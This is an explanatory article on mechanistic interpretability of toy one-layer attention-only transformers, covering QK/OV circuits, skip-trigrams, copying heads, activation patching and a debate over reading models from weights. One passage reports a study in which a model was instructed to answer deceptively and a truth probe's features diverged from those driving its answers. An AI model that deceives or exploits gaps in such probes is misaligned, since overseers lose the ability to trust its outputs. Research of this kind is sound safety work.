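# Toy one-layer transformers and the first causal-circuit studies of language models

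## Small transformers and how a causal path is traced

A toy transformer is a language model, or a network built like one, small enough for a person to work out what its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) do. The transformer architecture dates from 2017 and underlies nearly all current AI chatbots. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers, and nobody can tell how it will behave by reading its weights. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, published in December 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied transformers with two layers or fewer and traced the path from input word to predicted word through the weights.

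Researchers call this kind of work mechanistic interpretability. It resembles recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Much of the motive is safety, since people keep discovering unexpected and sometimes harmful behaviour in large models years after training. Small models are easier to study, but they may be so simple that what holds in them fails in the models people use.

### One prompt, step by step

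*Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI*, in Quanta Magazine, gives the example prompt "Doctor Smith went to the store because Doctor". A person expects "Smith" next.

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Different models split text differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). This example treats each of the eight words as one token. The model then looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding. The largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and gives each one a vector of 1,600 numbers (nostalgebraist, 2020, in the blog post *interpreting GPT*). Another vector marks the token's position in the text.

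Each position has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer computes something from it and adds the result to it.

In a standard transformer each layer starts with attention, which consists of several heads working side by side. Heads are the only parts that move information from one position to another. At every position a head multiplies the residual-stream vector x by three weight matrices, which gives a query (W_Q x), a key (W_K x) and a value (W_V x). To update the last position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at each position up to and including it, never a later one, and divides by the square root of the number of entries in a key. A function called softmax (exponentiate every score, then divide by the total) turns these scores into attention weights that add up to one. The head averages the values using those weights and multiplies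 the average by a fourth matrix, W_O:

output at position i = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j

Here A_ij is the attention weight from position i to position j. Suppose the query at the second "Doctor" matches the key at "Smith" closely enough to give "Smith" a weight of 0.9. Then most of what the head adds to the last position is a transformed copy of the vector at "Smith". The formula also shows that W_Q and W_K determine where the head takes information from, while W_V and W_O determine what information it moves. Elhage and colleagues rely throughout on the fact that these two questions can be studied separately.

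The MLP layer comes next and processes each position separately. It computes W_2 σ(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2, where σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of σ(W_1 x + b_1) are the neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as residual stream dimensions.

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at the final "Doctor" into a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The model does this at all eight positions, so it also predicts what follows "went" and "the", although a chat window never shows those predictions.

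In training, the loss measures how bad a prediction was. It is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and its unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. If the next token was "Smith" and the model gave it a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69 nats; at 0.05 it is 3.0 nats. A model that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8 nats on every token. Even an average improvement of 0.1 nats means about 10% more probability on the right token (in the geometric mean).

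The feature of all this that makes tracing possible is the adding. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the residual stream after layer L as

h_L = h_0 + Σ_k (Attn_k + MLP_k),

the embedding plus every output so far. The unembedding is linear, so the logit for "Smith" is also a sum, with one term for each component that contributed to it. (This sets aside a rescaling step that comes up below.) Linearity helps between layers too. One can multiply the output weights of an early component by the input weights of a later one and get a single matrix that connects them directly, however many layers lie in between. Elhage and colleagues call these virtual weights.

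### What a toy model leaves out

The Anthropic group removed most of the layers and then all of the MLPs, which leaves an attention-only transformer. They said they dropped the MLPs because they had made much less progress with them, and because attention heads had no counterpart in the vision networks that earlier researchers had analyzed, so it made sense to study the heads in isolation.

They also ignored biases (constants such as b_1 above) and layer normalisation, which rescales each vector before a layer uses it. Dropping biases does not, in principle, limit what a model can compute, because an extra dimension that always equals one can reproduce them. Layer normalisation is harder to remove. Most of it can be folded into the neighbouring weights, but a scale factor that varies with the input remains.

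The serious omission is the lack of MLP layers, which Elhage and colleagues called a major weakness. MLP layers contain two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads in a full model depend on their outputs, so an attention-only analysis could explain less than one third of the model. Later toy models include MLPs but keep the number of layers, or the task, small.

Size also matters because signals in a large model have to share space in the residual stream. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, about 100 times as many neurons have already added to the stream as it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in the model's internal activity that represents one recognisable property of the input. The usual hypothesis, called superposition, is that models store more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions.

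### Correlation and cause inside a model

Even if a pattern of activity in a model reliably tracks whether a sentence is in the past tense, the model may not use that information.

The standard tool for finding such patterns is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's internal activity. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested probes on a property that was useless for the network's task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help. Probes still recovered tense from these networks with roughly 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and did about as well on networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from pretrained word vectors. When the networks started from random vectors instead,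 accuracy fell to just over 60%.

Those were pre-transformer networks. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap in Google's transformer Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they instructed to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They compared the features that an existing truth probe relied on with the features that the model's answer was most sensitive to, and the two lists barely overlapped. Removing features on both lists flipped 13 to 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When they ranked the features on one half of the data and tested on the other, the gap shrank to 12% against 8.5%, so the ordering seems more reliable than the size of the gap.

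Probes can also miss activity that affects the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in transformers that count objects in images, swapping middle-layer activity changes the answer even though a probe can hardly recover the count from it. In the final layer, the count was easy to read but had no influence on the output. To find out whether a part matters, researchers have to change it and observe the output.

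### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation removes a component's output, or replaces it with something uninformative, to see what depends on it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a made-up model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". If the head's output is set to zero, the neuron no longer receives the combination and stops raising that logit. But zero is an arbitrary choice, and the component may never output it in normal use. Many researchers prefer mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a dataset.

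When a model processes "The Colosseum is in", a component might matter because the text is English, because it states a location, or because of the particular landmark. Ablating the component disrupts its response to all of these at once, while activation patching isolates one of them. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one chosen value with the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that value carried information about the landmark, since the rest of the prompt is the same. Pairing "The Colosseum is in" with "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead pick out the parts that handle language.

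Lincroft and colleagues give a real example, using the Eiffel Tower instead of the Louvre. They copied the layer-20 residual stream at "Tower" into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris". When they converted the same vector directly into tokens, "France" ranked first and "Paris" third. Reading the vector this way would have led to a slightly different conclusion than the intervention did.

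What a patching result means depends on the direction of the patch.
Patching values from a working run into a broken one tests whether a part is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour, while patching from a broken run into a working one tests whether the part is *necessary* for it. In the Nobel example, where random words replace the phrase in the broken run, the first test identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head has no effect without the word "Peace". The second identifies the head, the neuron and both words.

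Necessity tests can understate a head's importance because some models contain backup heads that become active when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so the ablated part looked much less important than it was. Patching results also apply only to the prompts in the experiment and don't establish what the same head does on other text.

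### Where the approach came from

The word "circuit" comes from work on vision. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues examined individual neurons of the image classifier InceptionV1 in *Zoom In* (2020), part of a series in the online journal Distill. They defined a circuit as a subgraph of the network, made up of a set of features and the weighted connections between them. Their best example was a family of neurons that detect curves, each at its own orientation. The weights that connect simpler curve detectors to a curve detector are arranged in the shape of the curve, so one can see the algorithm in them. To check their explanation, the researchers set all the weights by hand to match it and got detectors that behaved much like the originals.

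They also proposed that similar features and circuits form across different models, a claim they labelled speculative. Researchers study small models in the hope that it is true. But they also found neurons that were hard to explain, including one that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two connected neurons each respond to five unrelated features, the single weight between them represents 25 relationships.

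Research on language models now uses "circuit" more loosely. The parts of a circuit can be whole attention heads or MLP layers, and researchers usually don't claim that the circuit they report is the smallest one. Elhage and colleagues also use "circuit" in a different sense, for certain products of a single head's weights.

Also in 2020, nostalgebraist published the logit lens, the direct conversion into tokens that gave "France" above. The method applies GPT-2's unembedding to the residual stream after every layer. Early layers often gave nonsense or shallow guesses, and later ones came closer to the final answer. In a passage that repeated the words "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" was predicted only in the very last layers, even though the phrase was a verbatim copy. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the logit lens unreliable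 on the models BLOOM and GPT Neo. Elhage and colleagues used the same linearity but thought the residual stream was the wrong object to study. Since it is only a sum, they preferred to trace each term to the logits, a method they call path expansion.

A separate argument concerned attention weights, which seem to explain a prediction by showing which words the network attended to most. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, took a network that judged a film review to be negative while attending strongly to "waste". They found a very different set of attention weights, centred on "was", that left the prediction at 0.01, where zero is fully negative. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this method separated the attention weights from the network that had learned to produce them, and searched for a new set for each review. They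 argued that a fair test would train a whole alternative model. When they did so, the alternatives were less extreme, and on most of the datasets their attention weights were less useful to a second, simpler network. They accepted Jain and Wallace's other evidence, that attention correlates only weakly with standard measures of a word's importance.

Both papers tested recurrent networks, an older design that processes text in order, so neither answers the question for transformers. Elhage and colleagues partly answered it for attention-only models. If a head acts alone, its attention pattern can be read literally, as long as one also works out what the head does with the token it attends to. But the pattern can be badly misleading when the head builds on another head's output.

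The closest precursor to activation patching in language models is a 2020 study of gender bias, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, by Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues. They borrowed a statistical method that separates a drug's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate step, such as the aspirin a patient takes for a side effect. After "The nurse said that", a GPT-2 model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To measure the indirect effect, the part of this change that passes through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it takes for "man". For the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but held the neuron at its value for "nurse".

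Vig and colleagues ran a similar test on attention, using sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and replacing "she" with "he". In the small version of GPT-2, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them. A randomly initialised model did not show this concentration. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect. Of the three most influential heads, one attended to the person the stereotype favours, one to the words just after that person, and one to the other person. Vig and colleagues established this by intervening on heads and inspecting attention patterns. They did not derive the patterns from the heads' weights, which is much harder in a 12-layer model than in one with a single layer of attention.

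## The one-layer attention-only model

The models that Elhage and colleagues trained for their 2021 paper typically had 12 attention heads per layer and 64 numbers in each query, key and value, which gives a residual stream of 12 × 64 = 768 dimensions. One had 32 heads of 128 numbers each. All of them could process up to 2,048 tokens at a time. The one-layer version embeds the tokens, applies a single layer of attention and unembeds the result. If one ignores layer normalisation, every step apart from the softmax inside each head is a matrix multiplication, so a short formula gives the logits and each part of it can be interpreted.

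### The zero-layer model

It helps to remove the attention layer too. Write the token at position i as a column vector t_i with about 50,000 entries, one per token in the vocabulary. All of them are zero except for a one in that token's place. The embedding matrix W_E turns t_i into a vector of 768 numbers, and the unembedding matrix W_U turns that vector directly into logits:

logits at position i = W_U W_E t_i

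Multiplying the two matrices gives a table with a row and a column for every token. The column for "Barack" contains a score for each token that might come next. Information never moves between positions in this model, so it can learn only bigram statistics, meaning which tokens tend to follow which. The model predicts best when each entry equals the logarithm of the probability that the row's token follows the column's token, up to an added constant for each column. If "Obama" follows "Barack" 80% of the time in the training text and "said" follows it 0.1% of the time, their ideal logits differ by ln(0.8/0.001), or about 6.7.

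A real model can only approximate this, because it computes all the entries from two much smaller matrices. *Paying Attention to Facts* (2025), which studies how much knowledge single attention layers can store, expresses the limit as a bound on rank, the number of linearly independent columns in a matrix. The table has 50,000 columns, but the rank of W_U W_E can't exceed the number of dimensions in the residual stream, here 768.

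Despite its name, the unembedding matrix W_U does not undo the embedding matrix W_E. If it did, W_U W_E would be the identity matrix, and the model would predict that every token repeats itself.

The same product appears in the formula for every transformer, because the residual stream always carries the embedding directly to the output. Elhage and colleagues call this route the direct path. In larger models, other components predict some of the bigram statistics and the direct path accounts for the rest. It often seems to handle pairs that no general rule of grammar covers, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

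### Path expansion

Now put the attention layer back. The residual stream at position j starts as W_E t_j. Substituting this into the formula for a head's output, and adding the outputs of all the heads h, gives the residual stream at position i after the attention layer:

W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij W_O^h W_V^h W_E t_j

where A^h_ij is the weight that head h gives to position j. Multiplying everything by W_U gives the logits:

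logits at position i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E) t_j

In the path expansion of the one-layer model, each term is a complete route from an input token to the logits, either along the direct path or through exactly one head. For the eight-token "Doctor Smith" prompt, the final logit for "Smith" in a 12-head model is therefore the sum of 97 numbers, one from the direct path and 12 × 8 = 96 from the heads.

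The product in brackets is what Elhage and colleagues call a head's OV circuit:

OV^h = W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E

It is another table with a row and a column for every token. The "Smith" column lists how much the head adds to each possible next token's logit when it gives "Smith" its full attention. If the head gives "Smith" a weight of 0.9, it adds 0.9 times those amounts.

The attention weights depend on a separate table. The current token's query is W_Q W_E t_i and an earlier token's key is W_K W_E t_j. Their dot product, the attention score before softmax, is

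score_ij = t_i^T (W_E^T W_Q^T W_K W_E) t_j

where T marks a transpose and W_Q absorbs the usual division by √64. The matrix in brackets is the QK circuit. Its entry in the row for "Doctor" and the column for "Smith" determines how strongly a current token "Doctor" attends to an earlier "Smith".

Running a model this way would be very inefficient, and the formula computes the same thing as the ordinary version, but it is easier to interpret. A single entry of W_V connects, say, dimension 312 of the residual stream to dimension 17 of a value vector, and neither dimension means anything by itself. The entries of the expanded tables connect tokens to tokens, so a person can judge whether they make sense.

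Layer normalisation is less of an obstacle here than in deeper models. The attention layer always receives one of about 50,000 embedding vectors, so Elhage and colleagues could normalise all of them in advance. The rescaling just before the unembedding remains, but it multiplies every term at a given position by the same number.

The first layer of a deeper model also reads embeddings directly, so some of this method applies to it. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) uses a related decomposition on GPT-2's first attention layer, separating the effect of a token's identity from the effect of its position. By analyzing only the weights, it explains several aspects of how GPT-2 joins the fragments of a split word.

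### Freezing the attention patterns

A one-layer model is not a linear function of its tokens, because changing a token also changes the attention weights. To isolate this complication, Elhage and colleagues imagined running the model once, recording all its attention weights, and then running it again with the recorded weights in place of newly computed ones. The only softmaxes before the logits are the ones that produce the attention weights, so the second run uses only matrix multiplication and addition, and its logits are a linear function of the tokens.

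Suppose one head gives "Smith" a weight of 0.9. If we freeze attention and replace "Smith" with "Jones", that head's contribution changes by exactly 0.9 times the difference between the "Jones" and "Smith" columns of its OV table. If we don't freeze attention, the replacement might also change the 0.9, and we would use the QK table to find out how. In this sense, we can study the two tables separately.

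Researchers at Anthropic have continued to hold attention patterns fixed. They did so in the attribution graphs they described in 2025 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's online series on this research. These graphs are diagrams of how features inside a model lead to its answer. A separate calculation accounts for the attention scores.

### "Keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay"

Elhage and colleagues describe a one-layer attention-only model as a bigram model combined with several skip-trigram models. A skip-trigram is a pattern "A … B C", in which an earlier token A and the current token B change the logit of C as the next token. In "keep it in mind", for example, a head attends from "in" (B) back to "keep" (A) and raises the logit of "mind" (C).

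Call the three tokens a, b and c. The path expansion gives the effect of one source token through one head as

change in the logit of c = f₁(a, b) × f₂(a, c)

where f₁ is the attention weight from b to a, and f₂ is the entry for a and c in the OV table. (Strictly, f₁ also depends on the rest of the prompt, because all the tokens compete for the same attention, and critics have argued that skip-trigrams are therefore an incomplete account.) No factor contains both b and c. By the time the head adds its output, the current token has already had its only influence, on how much attention to pay.

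An example with invented numbers illustrates the consequence. For the prompts "keep it in" and "keep it at", suppose that a head's attention score for "keep" is 2 when the current token is "in" and 1 when it is "at", and that every other score is zero. Softmax over the three tokens then gives "keep" a weight of e²/(e² + 2) = 0.79 in the first prompt and e/(e + 2) = 0.58 in the second. Suppose also that the "keep" column of the OV table has the values 3 for "mind" and 2 for "bay", and that the other tokens affect neither word.

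| Prompt | Attention to "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep it in | 0.79 | 2.36 | 1.57 |
| keep it at | 0.58 | 1.73 | 1.15 |

The head correctly raises the likelihood of "keep it in mind" and "keep it at bay", but it also raises the likelihood of "keep it in bay" and "keep it at mind". After "at", it boosts "mind" more than "bay".

The problem would remain with other numbers. Attention scales the whole "keep" column up or down, so the ratio of "mind" to "bay" is 3 to 2 in both rows. The head can avoid affecting "keep … in bay" only if "in" does not attend to "keep", which would lose "keep … in mind", or if "keep" has no effect on "bay", which would lose "keep … at bay".

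Elhage and colleagues call these errors skip-trigram "bugs". They often found these bugs in the expanded weights, but they think the tradeoff is probably good for the model overall.

The whole model can still favor "keep it at bay" over "keep it at mind" despite the bug. Suppose the direct path puts "bay" 2 points above "mind" whenever the current token is "at". The head adds 1.15 to "bay" and 1.73 to "mind", which narrows the gap to 2 + 1.15 − 1.73 = 1.42, so "bay" still scores higher. However, the direct path can't target the correction to this phrase, because it makes the same adjustment after every "at", whether or not "keep" came earlier.

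Two heads could handle the two phrases properly. One would attend from "in" to "keep" and raise only "mind", and the other would attend from "at" to "keep" and raise only "bay". But "keep" begins many other phrases, as do thousands of other tokens. *An OV coherent toy model of attention head superposition* points out that the OV circuit depends only on the source token, so a single head can't raise different tokens for skip-trigrams that share a source. When there are more such skip-trigrams than heads, a model can't give each its own head and may spread them across several heads at once.

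Elhage and colleagues did not measure how much the bugs increase prediction loss or test whether larger models have them too. They guessed that other effects would partly mask the bugs in larger models. They were excited to have found, by reading weights, a systematic error that would puzzle someone who saw only the model's outputs.

### What is in the tables

The two phrases above are convenient illustrations, but the Transformer Circuits Thread's *Attention heads dump (n_head=12, d_head=64 (a))* has automatically generated lists for a 12-head model. Each row gives a source token, the current tokens that attend to it most strongly, and the next tokens whose logits it raises most. The rule that selects the rows favours large entries and, slightly, common tokens, so the rows show the strongest patterns and may not be typical.

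These are some of the rows for the first head:

| Source token | A current token that attends to it | Next tokens it raises |
|---|---|---|
| back | and | forth (3.81) |
| up | and | down (3.71) |
| eating | and | drinking (3.42) |
| twitter | / | status (3.15) |
| good | or | bad (2.80), evil (2.56) |
| left | \ | right (2.77), middle (1.66) |

Each number is an OV entry minus the average over all next tokens. At full attention and before the final rescaling, adding 3.81 to a token's logit multiplies its odds relative to an unaffected token by about 45. Most rows are familiar word pairs. The "twitter" row probably comes from the web addresses of individual tweets, which contain "/status/". The last row is from LaTeX, a typesetting language used for mathematics, in which a bracket opened with "\left" must be closed with "\right".

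The tables also contain what look like bugs. The head attends to "back" from "and", but also from "years", "weeks", "days" and "months". The OV column for "back" is the same in all these cases, so the head also raises the logit of "forth" when the current token is "years".

Many of the patterns Elhage and colleagues found depend on how the tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, treats unusual characters. It keeps a backslash separate from the letters after it, so in LaTeX a backslash token indicates that a command name comes next. It merges runs of spaces, so a single token can show how far a line of code is indented. Other patterns make sense only to someone who knows the subject. After "Israel … K", one head makes "nes" more likely, which is the next piece of "Knesset", Israel's parliament. The researchers suggest typing puzzling skip-trigrams into a search engine to see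 how it completes them.

### Copying

Most heads used a very large share of their capacity for copying. In a copying head, the OV table makes each source token raise its own logit and, to a lesser extent, the logits of similar tokens. The QK table restricts attention to tokens that could plausibly come next. In LaTeX, for example, a head at "$\" attends to an earlier "lambda" and raises the logit of "lambda". In web pages, a head at ">&" attends to an earlier "nbsp" (the code for a space that can't break across lines) and raises the logit of "nbsp".

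A copying head could therefore help predict "Smith" in the "Doctor Smith" example. The final "Doctor" attends to "Smith" because surnames often follow "Doctor" in the training text, and the OV table then raises the logit of "Smith". This is a simple form of in-context learning, in which text earlier in the prompt improves prediction without changing the weights. But the head doesn't use the order of the earlier words, in which "Smith" came directly after the first "Doctor". It would raise "Smith" in the same way if the prompt were "Mrs Smith went to the store because Doctor". Using that word order takes two heads in successive layers.

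Copying is easy to see in the larger model's lists, in the Transformer Circuits Thread's *Attention heads dump (n_head=32, d_head=128)*. The first head's strongest entries are mostly punctuation marks that raise themselves. An exclamation mark raises "!" most, followed by "!!" and "!!!". Lower in the list, a dash with a space before it, " –", raises itself most, but it also raises "colour", "favour", "centre" and "grey". British publishers often use this dash where American ones use a longer one without spaces, so the head probably uses the spaced dash as a sign that the text is British.

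Another kind of copying completes words that the tokeniser has split. The tokeniser usually attaches a space to the start of a word, so " Ralph" in the middle of a sentence is one token. At the start of a paragraph or after an opening quotation mark there is no space, and the rarer form "Ralph" becomes two tokens, "R" and "alph". Some heads partly specialise in this case. When the current token is "R", they attend to an earlier " Ralph" and make "alph" more likely. The head is in effect copying a name, although the token it attends to differs from the one it predicts.

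The skip-trigram " Ralph … R alph" works because the spelling of " Ralph" determines both which token should attend to it ("R") and which token should come next ("alph"). The head has to store this association separately for each name, as entries in its QK and OV tables.

### Heads that follow position

In a few heads, attention depends mainly on token position. Elhage and colleagues show one such head that attends to either the current token or the previous one.

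The QK table above has no information about position, so it cannot produce this behaviour alone. These models also have a vector of sine and cosine waves for each position, which they add just before computing queries and keys. For a wave of frequency ω, position j has the pair (cos ωj, sin ωj). The QK weights can rotate the key's pair by ω, turning it into (cos ω(j+1), sin ω(j+1)). Its dot product with the pair for a query at position i, (cos ωi, sin ωi), is then cos ω(i − j − 1), which is largest when j = i − 1. Summing over many frequencies makes the peak at the previous token stand out, and other rotations select other distances.

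In this design, the position vectors never enter the values or the residual stream, so the OV table and the direct path need no correction for position. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) expands a one-layer, one-head model in which the position vectors are part of the residual stream. In that model, the QK circuit, the OV circuit and the direct path each split into a part for the token and a part for its position.

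### An eigenvalue test for copying

Reading long lists of entries is a slow way to decide whether a head copies, so Elhage and colleagues wanted a number they could compute from the weights. They used eigenvalues. A vector v is an eigenvector of a matrix M, with eigenvalue λ, if Mv = λv. Multiplying v by M then just scales it by λ, which reverses its direction if λ is negative.

For an OV table, v is a weighted combination of tokens. A positive λ means that attending to this combination raises the logits of the same combination, so a head that copies should have mostly positive eigenvalues. For example, if λ is positive and v has positive entries for plural words and negative entries for singular words, attending to plural words as a group raises the logits of plural words and lowers those of singular words, while attending to singular words does the reverse. A narrower eigenvector might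 represent the different capitalisations of a single word.

For comparison, a random matrix has positive and negative eigenvalues in equal measure, and many are complex. Elhage and colleagues found roughly this pattern in their models' OV tables before training. After training, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model were significantly copying by this measure, which agreed with what the researchers saw when they inspected the weights directly.

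Finding the OV table's non-zero eigenvalues takes little compute because each head has an internal dimension of only 64. The table is the product of W_U W_O, which is 50,000 by 64, and W_V W_E, which is 64 by 50,000. Multiplying them in the opposite order gives a 64-by-64 matrix with the same non-zero eigenvalues.

Positive eigenvalues don't prove that every token raises itself, though. Take a vocabulary of only two tokens, P and Q, and this OV table:

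| | Source P | Source Q |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the logit of P | −1 | −3 |
| Added to the logit of Q | 2 | 4 |

The table's eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive, but attending to P lowers the logit of P and raises that of Q. This can happen because the eigenvectors are not at right angles. The sum of the eigenvalues, here 3, always equals the sum of the diagonal entries, which hold each token's effect on itself. All-positive eigenvalues therefore guarantee copying on average, but P's diagonal entry can still be negative because Q's is large enough to offset it.

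The diagonal entries provide another measure of copying, and in the trained models they were strongly skewed towards positive values. One can also count how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's, or how often its own logit is at least among the few it raises most. Elhage and colleagues found that all these measures indicated copying, but they considered none of them a fully reliable definition. They still treated mostly positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying, partly because these would be unlikely by chance.

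Copying has no sharp boundary, so a count such as 10 out of 12 depends somewhat on what one counts as copying. In slightly larger models, the researchers often saw heads that copied some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps a model choose pronouns and verb endings. These heads copy properties that many tokens share, rather than a particular token.

The blog post *An induction head in disguise chasing grammar in a character* uses the same test to look for a copying head in a small transformer with six layers of four heads each.

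### The size of the tables

The complete tables are too large for a person to take in. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each expanded OV or QK table has about 2.5 billion entries. A layer of 12 heads has 24 such tables, and with the direct path the total comes to more than 60 billion entries.

The entries are far from independent. Each OV table is the product of two matrices with 3.2 million entries each, so 6.4 million numbers determine all 2.5 billion. *Paying Attention to Facts* shows that the rank of a head's OV table is at most the dimension of its value vectors, and the rank of its QK table is at most the dimension of its queries and keys. According to the same paper, the dimension of the value vectors matters more for how much a model can store than the dimension of the queries and keys. Elhage and colleagues hoped that some way of decomposing the matrices would produce a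 much shorter summary, but they had not settled on one.

Individual entries can be hard to interpret too. Adding a constant to all the scores for a given current token does not change the softmax result, so a QK entry of 30 need not mean the same thing when the current token is "and" as when it is "years". The published lists for the 12-head model correct for this by subtracting each token's score for a special start-of-text token, while those for the 32-head model subtract the average score. Elhage and colleagues say there is no clearly right choice. A head may also have a weight of zero for a useful pattern only because another head already handles it, so its table does not show that the pattern matters.

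These problems are familiar in statistics, where regression coefficients are hard to interpret when the variables overlap. Elhage and colleagues made the comparison to regression themselves, claiming to understand the one-layer model as one can understand a giant linear regression from its weights, or a large database from knowing what a query does. They thought there was "no longer any algorithmic mystery" about how the model turns tokens into logits, but that it contained too much for anyone to keep in mind at once.

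## How completely a one-layer model can be understood

Elhage and colleagues described a one-layer attention-only model as a collection of bigram and skip-trigram tables that a person can read from the weights without running the model. In 2023 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that this description is mathematically false. He added that even if a model contained only bigrams and skip-trigrams, nobody could read them from its weights without knowing something about the text it processes.

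### Four strings

Shlegeris's counterexample is a language with only four texts: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. Each letter is a token, and the model has to predict the fourth from the first three.

The third letter is always Q, so bigrams don't help predict the fourth. The fourth letter is T if the text starts with AC or BD, and F if it starts with AD or BC. Half of the texts that contain A end in T and half end in F, and the same is true of B, C and D, so no single earlier letter helps predict the answer.

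Combining skip-trigrams doesn't help either, because a skip-trigram model can only add their effects together. Let a, b, c and d be the amounts by which A, B, C and D favour T over F when the current token is Q, and let q be the bigram effect of Q itself. To get all four texts right, the model needs

a + c + q > 0 and b + d + q > 0 (for ACQT and BDQT),

a + d + q < 0 and b + c + q < 0 (for ADQF and BCQF).

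Adding the two conditions on the first line gives a + b + c + d + 2q > 0, and adding the two on the second gives a + b + c + d + 2q < 0, so no choice of numbers satisfies all four conditions. The lowest loss such a model can reach is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which it would get by giving T and F equal probability every time.

A one-layer transformer with two heads can get all four right. This table lists each head's attention score from Q to each token, and what the head adds to the logits if it attends fully to that token. (Shlegeris used much larger scores, but these work the same way. The 5s are also just for illustration.)

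| Token | Head 1 score | Head 1 adds | Head 2 score | Head 2 adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −20 | nothing | 20 | nothing |
| B | 20 | nothing | −20 | nothing |
| C | 0 | 5 to T | 0 | 5 to F |
| D | 0 | 5 to F | 0 | 5 to T |
| Q | −20 | nothing | −20 | nothing |

Take the prompt BCQ. Head 1's scores are 20, 0 and −20, so softmax gives B all but about two billionths of the attention, and the head adds essentially nothing. Head 2's scores are −20, 0 and −20. Nearly all of its attention goes to C, and it adds 5 to F, the right answer. The other prompts work out like this:

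| Prompt | Head 1 attends to | Head 2 attends to | Logit of T | Logit of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACQ | C | A | 5 | 0 |
| ADQ | D | A | 0 | 5 |
| BCQ | B | C | 0 | 5 |
| BDQ | B | D | 5 | 0 |

If T and F are the only options, a lead of 5 gives the right letter a probability of 0.993 and a loss of 0.007 nats.

### Competition for attention

Head 1 gives C a score of 0 in both ACQ and BCQ, and its OV entries for C are the same in both. But the head adds 5 to T in one case and nothing in the other. This happens because the softmax denominator includes every token the head could attend to, so a high score for B takes attention away from C. The effect of C therefore depends on whether A or B came before it, which a skip-trigram can't express. Elhage and colleagues mentioned the denominator in a footnote but did not pursue it. Shlegeris pointed out that longer patterns would not be enough either,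 because for any fixed n, one-layer attention-only models can compute functions that no list of n-token patterns can reproduce.

His broader objection was that understanding a weight should mean being able to tell what role it plays without looking at the other weights or the data. Head 1's entries for B fail this test. B's OV column is all zeros, so a list of the head's strongest skip-trigrams, like the one published for the 12-head model, would leave B out, even though B's high score switches the head off. Shlegeris suggested that a real head might make related nouns more likely in news articles but switch off in code by attending strongly to Python keywords and adding nothing. He didn't claim that trained models do this, but he wouldn't rule it out without evidence.

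Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2021 paper, replied that he thought of this as competition between skip-trigrams. He had known that they compete for attention but hadn't realised that this could produce the behaviour in the example. He compared it to proteins, which bind to some proteins more readily than to others. A protein with a high binding affinity can block another from binding, but a table of affinities still describes the proteins correctly, as long as one remembers the blocking. He also said that "independent", in the paper's description of the skip-trigram models, meant that the heads were independent of each other, not the skip-trigrams within a head.

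The two of them agree on the mathematics but still disagree about the role of the data. The weights above also determine what the model does with the prompt CDQ, which never occurs. Both heads split their attention equally between C and D, and T and F get 5 points each. This tie is as much a part of the model as its answer to ACQ if we study only the weights, but if we know which texts occur, we can ignore it and describe the model in a sentence.

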